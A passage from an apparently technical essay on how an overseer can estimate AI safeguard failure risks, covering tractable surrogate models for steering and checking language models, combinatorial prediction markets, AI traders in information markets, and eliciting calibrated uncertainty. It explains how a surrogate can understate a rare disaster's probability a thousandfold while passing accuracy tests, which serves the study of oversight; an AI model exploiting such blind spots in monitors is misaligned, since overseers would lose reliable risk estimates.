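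Like the hardness results for logic, these theorems concern the worst case. Peharz points out that tractable models often compete well with intractable ones in practice. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that beliefs will fit in a small circuit, but a particular AI system's beliefs may still do so.

### A thousandfold error that looks small

Whether a close approximation is close enough depends on the question. If its total variation distance from the true distribution is below 0.001, every marginal probability is within 0.001 of the true value. An error that small hardly matters for an event with a 30% chance, but it could be larger than the entire probability of a rare disaster.

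Leland and Choi's Proposition 3.2 describes a family of examples. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, and a surrogate model puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. The surrogate spreads the missing probability over all the other outcomes, so it makes each of them 1.001 times as likely as it really is. The total variation distance is

0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999,

which is below 0.001, although the surrogate understates the risk a thousandfold. By making the disaster rarer, we can bring the distance as close to zero as we like while the ratio stays at a thousand.

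Ordinary testing may not reveal the error. If the overseer draws 1,000 random cases from the real system, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a disaster. The evidence would then favour the surrogate, which assigns the whole record about 2.7 times as much probability as the true distribution does.

Conditional probabilities can be wrong in the same way. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is skilled and 90% of skilled attempts succeed. A surrogate that put their success rate at 0% but was right about everything else would have a total variation distance of only 0.0009 from the truth. So an overseer who asks "What happens if the attacker is skilled?" can get an answer that is 90 percentage points off from a model that passed a strict test of overall accuracy.

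To avoid this, the overseer would have to require that every probability be right to within some *factor*, such as 1.1. Leland and Choi prove that this condition implies a small total variation distance, and their disaster example shows that the converse is false. Meeting the condition for all marginals is NP-hard even for Bayesian networks, which some prediction markets use to link related bets.

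### Fast marginals without a small circuit

Arithmetic circuits can compactly represent all the well-known models with tractable marginals. But *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can have tractable marginals and no compact circuit, assuming that some counting problems can't be solved in polynomial time (which follows if P ≠ NP).

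Their argument uses a query that circuits answer quickly as a by-product: "What is the probability that exactly k of these events happen?" In the safeguard circuit, we attach a symbol t to every failure and multiply out:

0.98 + 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5t)² = 0.985 + 0.01t + 0.005t².

The number in front of each power of t is the probability of that many failures. Exactly one safeguard fails in 1% of attempts, and both fail in 0.5%. Any distribution with a small circuit allows this calculation, so a distribution for which the query is hard can't have a small circuit.

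Broadrick and colleagues built such a distribution from parity constraints, each of which requires an odd number of events in a certain group to happen. In the earlier example of three coin-like events, the third happens exactly when both or neither of the first two do, which is a parity constraint. Marginals are easy to compute because standard methods for linear equations can count the independent constraints, each of which halves the number of possible combinations. But counting the combinations in which exactly k events happen is #P-hard.

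This means there could be new kinds of model that represent more than circuits can and still compute marginals quickly. It also shows that we should call a model "tractable" only for specific queries. For example, someone overseeing thirty safeguards could have a model that quickly computes the failure rate of any group of them but takes impractically long to compute the chance that exactly five fail.

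### Surrogates for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability for every possible next token. An overseer may want to know something about the whole text, such as the chance that it will be toxic. To calculate this exactly, we would have to add up the probabilities of all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens.

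Several research groups have therefore trained a tractable surrogate on text from the language model and put the question to the surrogate. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, which is a type of probabilistic circuit. At each step it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the state determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. The chance of meeting a condition is then

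P(condition | text so far) = Σ P(state | text so far) × P(condition | state),

where the sum runs over the hidden states. For example, suppose a model has two states with probabilities 80% and 20%, and a keyword will appear in 10% of continuations from the first and 60% from the second. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. A program can work backwards from the end of the text to calculate the second factor for every state in advance, and then reuse it for any text.

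To steer the language model, the program multiplies each candidate token's probability by the surrogate's estimate of how likely the text is to meet the condition if that token comes next. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which does this for conditions that a simple machine can check by reading the text once, such as "contains these three words". Using Ctrl-G, a 7-billion-parameter language model paired with a 2-billion-parameter hidden Markov model beat the much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under such conditions.

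*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) extended the method to properties such as toxicity. Its classifier gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to score the whole text. This makes the calculation tractable, but the word "kill" has the same weight in "kill the process" as in "kill the neighbours". Weng and colleagues confirmed that these classifiers match toxicity scores less well than neural networks do.

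The method still worked well for its purpose. When GPT-2 Large generated 25 continuations per prompt, at least one was toxic for 25.4% of prompts without control and 1.6% with TRACE. Generating text took about 10% longer with TRACE. For the newer Gemma-2B, a surrogate trained on 10 million samples reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 23% to 2%, and one trained on 1 million reduced it to 3%.

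### How far the surrogates are from the models

TRACE calculates the exact chance of a non-toxic text, but only for the surrogate's continuations. Weng and colleagues' main results measure how toxic the finished texts were, and don't compare the surrogate's probabilities with how often the language model's continuations would have been toxic.

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, looked at the gap more directly. The researchers gave an ordinary hidden Markov model the words "they fired the coach after just one", then replaced "coach" with "employee". The change should have made "season" and "game" much less likely to come next, but the model's predictions hardly changed.

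We should expect this kind of insensitivity because everything the surrogate carries over from the earlier text has to pass through its hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information shared between earlier and later text can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, the limit is 10 bits, whether the earlier text is a sentence or a book. Increasing the number of states to 16,384 raises the limit only to 14 bits.

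Their method, LTLA, uses the language model's internal representation of the text to predict the hidden state, and leaves the rest of the surrogate unchanged. The limit still applies, but the surrogate uses its bits better. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually follows, fell by roughly 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

This barely showed up in the usual tests of control. When the task was to write a sentence containing given words, the old and new surrogates both met the condition 100% of the time, although the new one's sentences were closer to human-written ones. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 1.6% to 1.5%. A perfect score on a strict condition is weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate, because the program blocks any token that would make the condition impossible to meet. Blocking those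 tokens depends only on whether the chance of meeting the condition is zero, not on how large it is.

Perplexity is a better measure of the gap, but it is an average, so it has the same weakness we saw in the disaster example. If the disaster is one possible outcome of a single prediction, understating its probability a thousandfold raises perplexity by only about 0.6%. If it depends on a whole 32-token continuation, the length Yidou-Weng and colleagues used, the increase is about 0.02%. A surrogate could improve on every published measure and still be useless for estimating the risk of a rare, harmful output. These experiments also used small language models, and the gap may well be larger for current frontier models, whose text can depend on details from many pages earlier.

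### When the full model can check the answer

In one application, the surrogate's errors only cause delay. Language models that write one byte (roughly one letter) at a time are slow, so developers sometimes have a faster model draft several bytes at once, which the full model then accepts or rejects. The simplest drafting models treat the bytes as independent. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a capital of South Africa. If "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" are equally likely, a model that chooses each letter separately can produce "Cretoria". Each letter is plausible by itself, but the combination is not. Similarly, the marginals for two safeguards can be right while the joint probability is wrong.

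Grivas and colleagues replaced the independent predictions with probabilistic circuits. The full EvaByte model, which has 6.5 billion parameters, accepted an average of 5.19 out of 8 independently drafted bytes. A circuit that mixed 32 sets of predictions raised this to 5.88, and one that mixed 128 sets raised it to 6.02. The smaller circuit was still faster overall because the larger one took longer to run. With a tree-shaped circuit, 16-byte drafts and some extra training, EvaByte generated text 5.15 times as fast as it did one byte at a time, and 1.17 times as fast as with the best independent drafts.

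The acceptance rate measures how close the two models are. Under the standard rule for accepting drafts, the chance that the full model accepts the next byte is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions for it. Rare outcomes hardly affect this number either. That does no harm here, because the full model checks every byte, and the final text has exactly the same distribution as if the full model had written it alone.

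An overseer can't check a surrogate's risk estimate in the same way. The full model can quickly evaluate one draft, but the probability of disaster depends on all possible continuations. Instead, the overseer can sample continuations from the full model and count the disasters. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one disaster 95% of the time, which would cast serious doubt on a surrogate's estimate of 1 in 1,000,000. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000,000 and the surrogate's estimate is 1 in a billion, the overseer needs about three million continuations for the same 95% chance of seeing a disaster.

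## Which bets a prediction market allows, and what its price then misses

A prediction market collects forecasts by letting traders bet on them. The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance will buy at any price below $0.80 and sell at any price above it, so people read the price as the traders' combined probability. The list of contracts limits what an overseer can ask, and the price combines the traders' answers into one number, so either can leave out information the traders have.

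### How the price moves

An ordinary exchange needs a buyer and a seller for every trade, and a market with many contracts and few traders may find no match at all. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this with a market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the formulas. If the market maker has sold qᵢ shares of outcome i, the price of that outcome is

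pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and b is a fixed number that determines how many shares it takes to move the price. A trader who buys or sells shares pays the resulting change in

C = b · ln Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b).

Suppose the outcomes are Yes and No, b is 100, and nobody has traded yet, so both prices are $0.50. A trader who gives Yes an 80% chance buys 138.63 Yes shares for $91.63, which raises the price of Yes to $0.80. The trader gains $47.00 if the outcome is Yes and loses the $91.63 if it is No, so the expected profit is $19.27. Stopping at $0.70 would reduce it to $16.70, and continuing to $0.90 would reduce it to $14.83.

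A trader who moves an outcome's price from p to p′ gains b · ln(p′/p) if that outcome happens. This is a proper scoring rule like Brier's, but with a logarithm instead of a square, and it applies to each trader in turn. A trader who cares only about the current trade therefore does best by moving the price to the probability they assign to the outcome.

With n outcomes, the market maker can lose at most b · ln n. If b = 100, a market on all 2³⁰ combinations of thirty events could lose up to $2,079, the same as thirty separate Yes/No markets combined. Letting traders bet on combinations therefore need not cost the organiser more money, but the prices are hard to compute.

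### Simple bets with hard prices

Most markets handle related bets separately. At a racetrack, a bet on a horse to win doesn't change the horse's odds of finishing in the top two, although logically it should. Similarly, if the filter and the monitor have separate markets, a trader who learns only that their failures are correlated has no reason to move either price.

A combinatorial market lets traders bet on combinations and keeps every price consistent with one joint distribution. Chen, Fortnow and their co-authors proved that computing exact prices under Hanson's rule is #P-hard even if traders may use only one of these languages:

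- *subset bets* on a ranking, such as "horse A finishes second, fourth or fifth" or "horse B or horse C finishes third";
- *pair bets* on a ranking, such as "horse A beats horse B";
- *two-event bets*, such as "the filter fails or the monitor fails".

The same is true if the two-event bets use "and" instead of "or".

Subset bets are hard to price even if each names only one horse and one position. With twenty horses, there are 400 such bets but about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings, and the formula for C has a term for every ranking. Each term is a product of twenty numbers, one for each horse in its position. The sum of these products is the permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix, and the permanent is #P-hard to compute. By choosing what to buy, traders could set up a market whose prices reveal the permanent of any matrix of zeros and ones. A market maker that could always compute exact prices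 quickly could therefore compute permanents quickly too.

The result for two-event bets applies directly to safeguards. An overseer can ask a forecaster about all 435 pairs of thirty events, one pair at a time. A market maker that accepts bets on those pairs must also update all the other prices to match after every trade, which in the worst case is as hard as counting combinations.

### What workable markets give up

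For subset bets, the same paper offers an approximation. The market maker keeps only a table of the probability that each horse finishes in each position, or 400 numbers for twenty horses. After a trade, it adjusts the entries the trader bet on, then rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. The market maker's losses remain bounded. But the table contains only marginal probabilities, so it can't show whether horse A tends to win when horse B comes second.

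Other designs store the prices in a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to those it directly depends on, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Pennock and Xia (2012), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, describe how Chen, Goel and Pennock did this for the US college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have about 9.2 quintillion possible combinations of results. The network links each game to the next one its winner plays. Traders can bet on who wins a game, or on who wins two linked games.

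This leaves out bets that connect distant parts of the tournament. With eight teams, a trader can bet that team 3 wins its opening game and team 1 wins the semi-final that follows. But the network can't handle the bet if the trader adds that team 8 wins the other semi-final, because an opening game in one half of the draw would then depend on a result in the other half, and the network has no link to record this.

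Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012) built a more general version in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. Their program groups closely linked variables into overlapping clusters and computes exact prices for bets within a cluster. In tests with 30 to 960 variables, the number of variables had little effect on speed, but clusters of around twenty variables slowed the program noticeably.

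When a bet links events in different clusters, the market maker has to approximate. It can keep the right probabilities inside each cluster, but it loses any part of the connection between clusters that the network can't represent. Suppose the designer put the filter and the monitor in separate clusters because nobody expected them to share a weakness. If a trader discovers a shared weakness and bets on it, the market maker may discard most of that information. The designer's assumptions about which events are related therefore limit how well prices can reflect the actual relationships.

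Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock use constraint generation instead of choosing a network. Their market maker prices small groups of contracts separately, which is fast, and then searches for logical rules that the prices break. For example, if "the filter fails" costs $0.01 and "both fail" costs $0.02, a trader can buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one and make a guaranteed profit. The market maker makes such trades itself until the prices are consistent.

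According to *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), this approach lets people trade almost any contract they can define, and the PredictWise election market has used it. But the market maker enforces only the rules its search finds, so the prices may not match any single joint distribution. Logical rules also can't supply missing knowledge, such as how often the two safeguards fail together.

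### Two traders who know the answer between them

A market's price may not reflect what its traders know, even if the market needs only one simple contract and can price it instantly. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) gives an example in which a single contract pays $1 if a certain candidate wins the US presidential election. One trader lives in Iowa and knows whether the candidate will win the state's caucus, an early contest in the race. The other is an analyst in Washington who knows whether the election result will match the caucus result.

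| | Candidate wins the caucus | Candidate loses the caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Election matches caucus | Contract pays $1 | Contract pays $0 |
| Election does not match caucus | Contract pays $0 | Contract pays $1 |

The Iowan knows the column and the analyst knows the row, so together they know what the contract will pay. But suppose both initially considered the four cells equally likely. Every column contains one winning cell and one losing cell, so the Iowan values the contract at $0.50 whatever happens in the caucus. The same is true of every row, so the analyst also values it at $0.50. Neither has a reason to trade or learns anything from the other, so the price stays at $0.50 indefinitely, as it would if neither knew anything.

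This is the pattern of the three coin-like events described earlier, in which any two look unrelated but together determine the third. More intelligent traders, larger rewards or a longer trading period would not help.

A second contract, on the caucus, solves the problem. The Iowan trades it until its price reaches $1 or $0. The analyst sees the new price and works out who will win the election, and the election price moves to the right value. The organiser had to accept bets on the caucus to learn about the election, even if the caucus was of no interest in itself.

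### Separable contracts

A contract is *non-separable* if, for some starting belief, every trader values it at one fixed price whatever they have learned, even though their combined knowledge would sometimes give it a different value. Otherwise it is *separable*. The election contract is non-separable because all the traders can value it at $0.50 even though its true value is always $0 or $1.

Michael Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable, then in every equilibrium its price converges to the value the traders would give it if they pooled their information. (In an equilibrium, no trader can do better by changing strategy alone.) If the price settled anywhere else, at least one trader would have information that made a trade profitable. If the contract is non-separable, there is some starting belief and some equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to the pooled-information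 value. Chen and colleagues extended the theorem to markets with several contracts. The theorem assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and can keep trading indefinitely.

Ostrovsky also provided a test for whether a contract is separable. Suppose the contract pays $1 or nothing, and the traders' combined knowledge always settles which. The contract is separable if we can assign a number to each thing each trader might learn so that the total for what they actually learn is positive whenever the contract pays and negative whenever it doesn't.

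For the Iowa contract, let the Iowan's numbers be w for a win and l for a loss, and the analyst's be m for a match and d for a difference. The contract pays after a win and a match, or after a loss and a difference, so we need w + m > 0 and l + d > 0. In the other two cases we need w + d < 0 and l + m < 0. No numbers can satisfy all four inequalities, because adding the first pair gives w + l + m + d > 0 and adding the second pair gives the same sum < 0.

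A contract on "both safeguards fail", which would suit an overseer interested in joint failure, passes the test. If one trader knows whether the filter will fail and another knows whether the monitor will, we can assign 1 to each failure and −2 to each success. The total is 2 if both fail, −1 if only one does and −4 if neither does. But a contract on "exactly one safeguard fails" has the same structure as the Iowa contract and does not pass.

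Feigenbaum and her co-authors had found a closely related condition in a simpler market, where each trader knows one yes-or-no fact and always bids honestly. Ueda (2020), in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market*, restates their result. The price reaches the contract's true value from every starting belief exactly when the contract is a *weighted threshold*, meaning we can assign each fact a weight such that the contract pays if the weights of the true facts add up to more than a fixed amount. For example, a contract that pays if at least two of three facts are true is a weighted threshold, but one that pays if an odd number of them are true is not.

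Ueda also shows that a contract like the Iowa one can work if the starting belief is not perfectly balanced. Suppose the candidate has a 60% chance of winning the caucus, and the election result has a 60% chance of matching the caucus result. An Iowan then values the election contract at $0.60 if they know the candidate will win the caucus and at $0.40 if they know the candidate will lose it, so the first trade reveals the caucus result.

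In practice this may not help much. If both chances were 50.1%, the Iowan would value the contract at $0.501 or $0.499. With b at 100, the Iowan would expect to make about $0.0002 by moving the price there, and the analyst would have to notice a change of a tenth of a cent. The theorem covers perfect traders, who would take that profit and notice that change, but real traders probably wouldn't do either.

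### How many contracts are enough

An organiser who doesn't know what the traders know might want contracts that work whatever the traders know. Chen and colleagues call a set of contracts *informative* about an event if it is separable and its final prices determine the event's probability. A contract that always pays $1 is separable but not informative, because its price is $1 whatever the event's probability. One contract for every possible combination of outcomes is always informative, but thirty yes-or-no events would require about a billion contracts.

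Asking about only one event may not greatly reduce the number of contracts needed. If the event occurs in k of the possible combinations and fails to occur in the other m, a market needs at least the smaller of k − 1 and m − 1 contracts to be informative whatever the traders know. For the event "an odd number of these thirty things happen", the minimum is 536,870,911 contracts. With fewer, there is always a way to divide the information between two traders so that they get stuck, as in Iowa.

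If the organiser knows what each trader might learn, one contract can be enough. It assigns a different power of ten to each possible piece of information and pays the sum of the amounts for those that turn out to be true. In Iowa, the contract could pay $1 for a caucus win or $10 for a loss, plus $100 if the election matches or $1,000 if it doesn't. The total is then $101, $110, $1,001 or $1,010, and each amount identifies one cell of the table. This contract is separable because its value is a sum of separate contributions from the traders' information. It is also strange, and few people would want to trade it.

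An organiser who prefers ordinary contracts could list natural ones and look for the smallest informative selection. This problem is NP-hard, even if every contract pays either $1 or nothing. Suppose there is a single trader who knows everything, and the event of interest happens in only one possible situation, in which none of the contracts pays. To distinguish that situation from the others, the organiser must select contracts so that at least one pays in each of the other situations. Finding the fewest contracts that do this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

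An organiser may still find a good selection in practice. Chen and colleagues also point out that real markets, which have only a few simple contracts, often forecast well. Their results concern whether a market reveals everything its traders know.

### AI traders with separable contracts

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI traders can bring out information when the contract allows it. He ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 using Hanson's rule. In each market, three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. Three private signals determined the answer, under rules that all the traders knew. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no, and might show, for example, whether sales in a certain country would exceed one million. Twelve teams, drawn from eight models, traded for three, six or nine rounds, with one trader acting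 in each round.

There were four versions of the problem:

- **Easy:** Each trader sees one signal. The contract pays if at least two signals are yes, and all three are.
- **Medium:** Each trader sees one signal. The contract pays if all three are yes, but the third trader's signal is no.
- **Hard:** The rules are the same as in Medium, but all three signals are yes.
- **Very Hard:** Each trader sees the other two traders' signals but not their own. The contract pays if exactly two are yes, but all three are.

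All four contracts are separable. For the Very Hard one, we can assign −1 to a trader who sees two yes signals, 4 to one who sees a single yes and −10 to one who sees none. The total is positive only when exactly two signals are yes (4 + 4 − 1 = 7), which is when the contract pays. It is −3 if all three are yes, −2 if one is and −30 if none are.

Perfect traders would settle even this market in three trades. The first trader sees two yes signals but can't tell whether there are two or three in total, so the price goes to $0.50. Two noes would have sent the price to zero, so everyone now knows that at least one of those two signals is yes.

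The second trader also sees two yes signals and leaves the price at $0.50. If the third trader's signal had been no, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to $1 or zero. The third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that the missing signal is yes, which means all three signals are yes, and move the price to zero.

The AI traders were much worse at this. For the January experiment, the table shows the median probability that final prices implied for the correct outcome, and how often the final price was within 0.1 of the truth ("correct"), within 0.1 of the midpoint ("undecided") or more than 0.9 from the truth ("confidently wrong"). The figures after the arrows are from a repeat in April 2026, with 576 markets and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

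| Version | Median, January | Correct | Undecided | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Near 1 | 68.5% → 80.6% | 3.9% → 0% | 5.8% → 0% |
| Medium | Near 1 | 69.3% → 100% | 4.6% → 0% | 15.2% → 0% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44.0% → 51.4% | 8.3% → 8.3% | 26.4% → 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 0.50 | 18.7% → 16.7% | 37.6% → 66.0% | 30.3% → 10.4% |

In the Very Hard version, the stronger models were confidently wrong about a third as often as the weaker ones, but they were not correct any more often. Two thirds of their markets ended near $0.50. This helps anyone who might have acted on a confident error, but a price near $0.50 doesn't tell an overseer what the traders knew. Stronger models released since April may do better.

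Some prices were also correct by luck. The weakest January teams' prices tended to end near $0.75 in both the Hard and the Very Hard versions, although the true value was $1 in one and $0 in the other.

The Very Hard version disguises a well-known logic puzzle in which each person can see everyone's hat or face except their own. When Galanis asked the January models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but their trading notes showed no sign that any of them had recognised it. People also struggle with such puzzles, and most seem to manage no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

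Several changes to the market made no detectable difference to its average accuracy. In half of the markets, traders could post public comments, so they could have announced their signals. But their public comments were on average less than half as long as their private notes, and they often withheld what they had seen. A trader who plans to trade again has a reason to withhold private information, since it is worth money until the others have it. Yet the first and second traders were hardly more open on their last turn, when sharing could no longer lose them money. Running longer markets and telling traders to plan ahead didn't detectably help either. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what he had learned from the earlier ones, and accuracy still did not improve detectably.

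### Three reasons for a price of $0.50

A price of $0.50 may mean that nobody knows the answer, that the contract gives informed traders no reason to move the price, or that the traders have failed to work out what the others know. An overseer can't tell which from the price alone, and each calls for a different remedy.

If nobody knows the answer, the overseer needs better-informed traders. In the Iowa case, the traders were already perfect, so only another contract could help. In the Very Hard markets, the contract was good enough for perfect traders, so better reasoning would have solved the problem. Asking the traders directly, including about what they expect others to say, might also have helped.

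Additional contracts could probably help there too, by reducing the reasoning traders need to do. If traders could also bet on each of the three signals, the first trader would move the prices of the two signals it had seen, the second would move the price of the remaining one, and the third trader could read all three signals from the prices. Galanis didn't test this, but the frontier models' perfect record in the Medium version suggests that they can handle problems that require little inference.

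Choosing such contracts requires knowing what kinds of information the traders have. That is usually difficult with human traders, who learn things in ways the organiser never sees. It may be easier with AI traders if the overseer decides which documents and tools each one receives.

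## What one number per forecaster leaves out

An overseer who doesn't want to run a market can question each forecaster separately and reward the answers using a proper scoring rule. The overseer usually asks for a single number, either the probability of an event or the expected value of a quantity, such as the number of security incidents next year.

### What a scoring rule can elicit

Suppose a forecaster reports r for a quantity that turns out to be y, and receives a penalty that depends on both. The penalty *elicits* a property of the forecaster's belief if, whatever the belief is, reporting that property gives a lower expected penalty than any other report. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) gives two standard examples. The penalty (r − y)² elicits the mean, and |r − y| elicits the median. If a forecaster believes that y is 1 with a probability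 of 30% and otherwise 0, the median is 0, so the forecaster does best to report 0 when the penalty is |r − y|.

No penalty elicits the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one did. A forecaster who is certain that y will be 0 would minimise its expected penalty by reporting a variance of 0, and so would one who is certain that y will be 1. A third forecaster gives each value a 50% chance, so its expected penalty for any report is the average of the other two forecasters' expected penalties for that report. Reporting 0 therefore minimises its expected penalty too, but the variance of its belief is 0.25. The same argument applies to any property that has the same value for two beliefs but a different value for a mixture of them.

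The overseer can get the variance by asking for two numbers, the mean of y and the mean of y². The penalty (r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)² elicits both, and the variance is r₂ − r₁². For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the second number adds nothing, because the variance is p(1 − p). For other quantities it can matter a great deal. For example, one forecaster might be sure there will be exactly one incident, while another expects either none or two, with equal probability. Both report a mean of 1, but their means of y² are 1 and 2, so the variances are 0 and 1.

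Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced *elicitation complexity*, the smallest number of values an overseer must elicit to compute a property. The square of the mean has a complexity of 1 because the overseer can ask for the mean and square it, even though no penalty elicits the square directly. The definition must restrict the questions, since a forecaster could otherwise encode an entire belief in the digits of one real number. Lambert and his co-authors require that each value be elicitable by itself. Frongillo and Kash instead require that some formula average to zero exactly when the report is right, as y − r does for the mean, where y is the outcome and r is the report. They prove that the variance has a complexity of 2 under this condition.

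Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, is another property we can't elicit by asking for one number. It is the average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases, which is close to what an overseer worried about disasters wants to know. Fissler and Ziegel showed that we can elicit it if we also ask the forecaster for the loss at which the worst 1% begins.

### Two coins with the same forecast

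A probability gives the complete distribution of a single yes-or-no event, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster knows a lot or very little. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. A forecaster should give heads a 50% chance on one flip of either coin. But the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other, and the chance of ten in a row is about 0.1% for the fair coin and still 50% for the other.

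Suppose a forecaster gives a monitor a 50% chance of missing an attack. That number alone doesn't show how likely the monitor is to miss ten attacks in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. If the monitor either catches every attack of this kind or misses them all, and the forecaster considers both equally likely, the chance is one half.

The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. Flipping the second coin once is enough to learn what it is, but no number of flips would improve the forecast for the fair coin. Researchers call the fair coin's uncertainty *aleatoric* and uncertainty that more knowledge would remove *epistemic*.

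The overseer can tell them apart by also asking for the chance of two heads in a row. If p is the coin's true probability of heads, the forecaster's answer for one flip is its mean for p, and its answer for two flips is its mean for p². The second answer minus the square of the first is the variance of p, which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other.

The same question works for the filter with a 1% failure rate. A forecaster who knows this rate gives two failures in a row a 0.01% probability. Another forecaster may think there is about an 82% chance that the rate is 0.1% and an 18% chance that it is 5%. This forecaster also gives one failure a 1% probability, but gives two in a row about 0.046%.

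### Learning from pairs of answers

A forecaster's record usually won't reveal this difference. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. This is a weak requirement. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecaster that always reports the overall base rate is calibrated. So is one that gives every coin a 50% chance of heads when the coins come from a bag with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. If the overseer flips each coin only once, the results look just like those from a bag of fair coins.

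Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, solved this by collecting two independent answers to each question. They trained a model to predict both, and let it see the first before predicting the second. If the model's probabilities are already right, seeing one answer can't improve its prediction of the other. The amount by which the prediction changes therefore measures what the model doesn't know. For an answer y, the estimated variance is

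V(y) = P(y) × [P(y again | y) − P(y)].

For heads, this formula gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 on the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 on the other coin. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its probabilities and these variances are both right, on average, for each group of cases it treats alike. They call this *second-order calibration*. It limits how wrong the probabilities can be. For example, if such a model reports 50% with a variance of at most 0.0005, the true probability is within 10 percentage points of 50% in at least 95% of those cases.

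They tested the method on small images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version added more classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with its actual squared error, added up over the classes.

| | Estimated, original | Actual, original | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
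|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but their estimate of it stayed the same, as did their ordinary calibration error of 0.03. An overseer who looked only at those two numbers would have missed the increase in error.

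The method was less reliable for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, then used its confidence scores to filter out false statements. The filter did at least as well as the usual alternatives. But a score that should never exceed 1 was occasionally 10,000 or more, mostly for malformed statements.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from two answers per case to any number k. In its example, a model gives a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. If the scans given that estimate are truly ambiguous, two independent doctors will disagree about half of them. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, the doctors will always agree, and the uncertainty comes from the model. Two answers per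 case are enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty under a quadratic measure like Brier's, but not to recover the whole distribution of true probabilities. The error in the model's estimate of that distribution shrinks at a rate of about 1/√k as k grows.

Dai and colleagues studied this remaining gap in simulated worlds where they could calculate every true probability. In one, models read memos about companies and estimated the chance of default. They compared a predictor of repeated outcomes with two targets, the distribution of such small samples and the full distribution of true probabilities. These targets can differ greatly. For example, two flips of a fair coin give 0%, 50% or 100% heads, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, although the coin's true probability of heads is always 50%.

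Several papers from 2026 study how to measure and use second-order calibration. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that forecasts with the same mean can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose a model forecasts 50% for two equally large groups of cases, with confidence in the first group and without confidence in the second. If the event happens 60% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated overall. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) worked out how much data the overseer needs to measure such errors. After they added a little noise to the forecasts, the uncertainty in their estimate of the second-order error shrank roughly as 1/√n for n pairs, and no method can do much better. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many pairs.

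*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive one. A 50% forecast has an expected quadratic penalty of 0.25 for either coin. An expert who can inspect the coin can't reduce that penalty for the fair coin, but can reduce it to zero for the other. Consulting the expert is therefore worthwhile only for the second coin, and only if the fee, measured on the same scale as the penalty, is less than 0.25. In the paper's experiments, separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped when they were not too closely correlated. When they rise and fall together, total uncertainty is nearly as good a guide.

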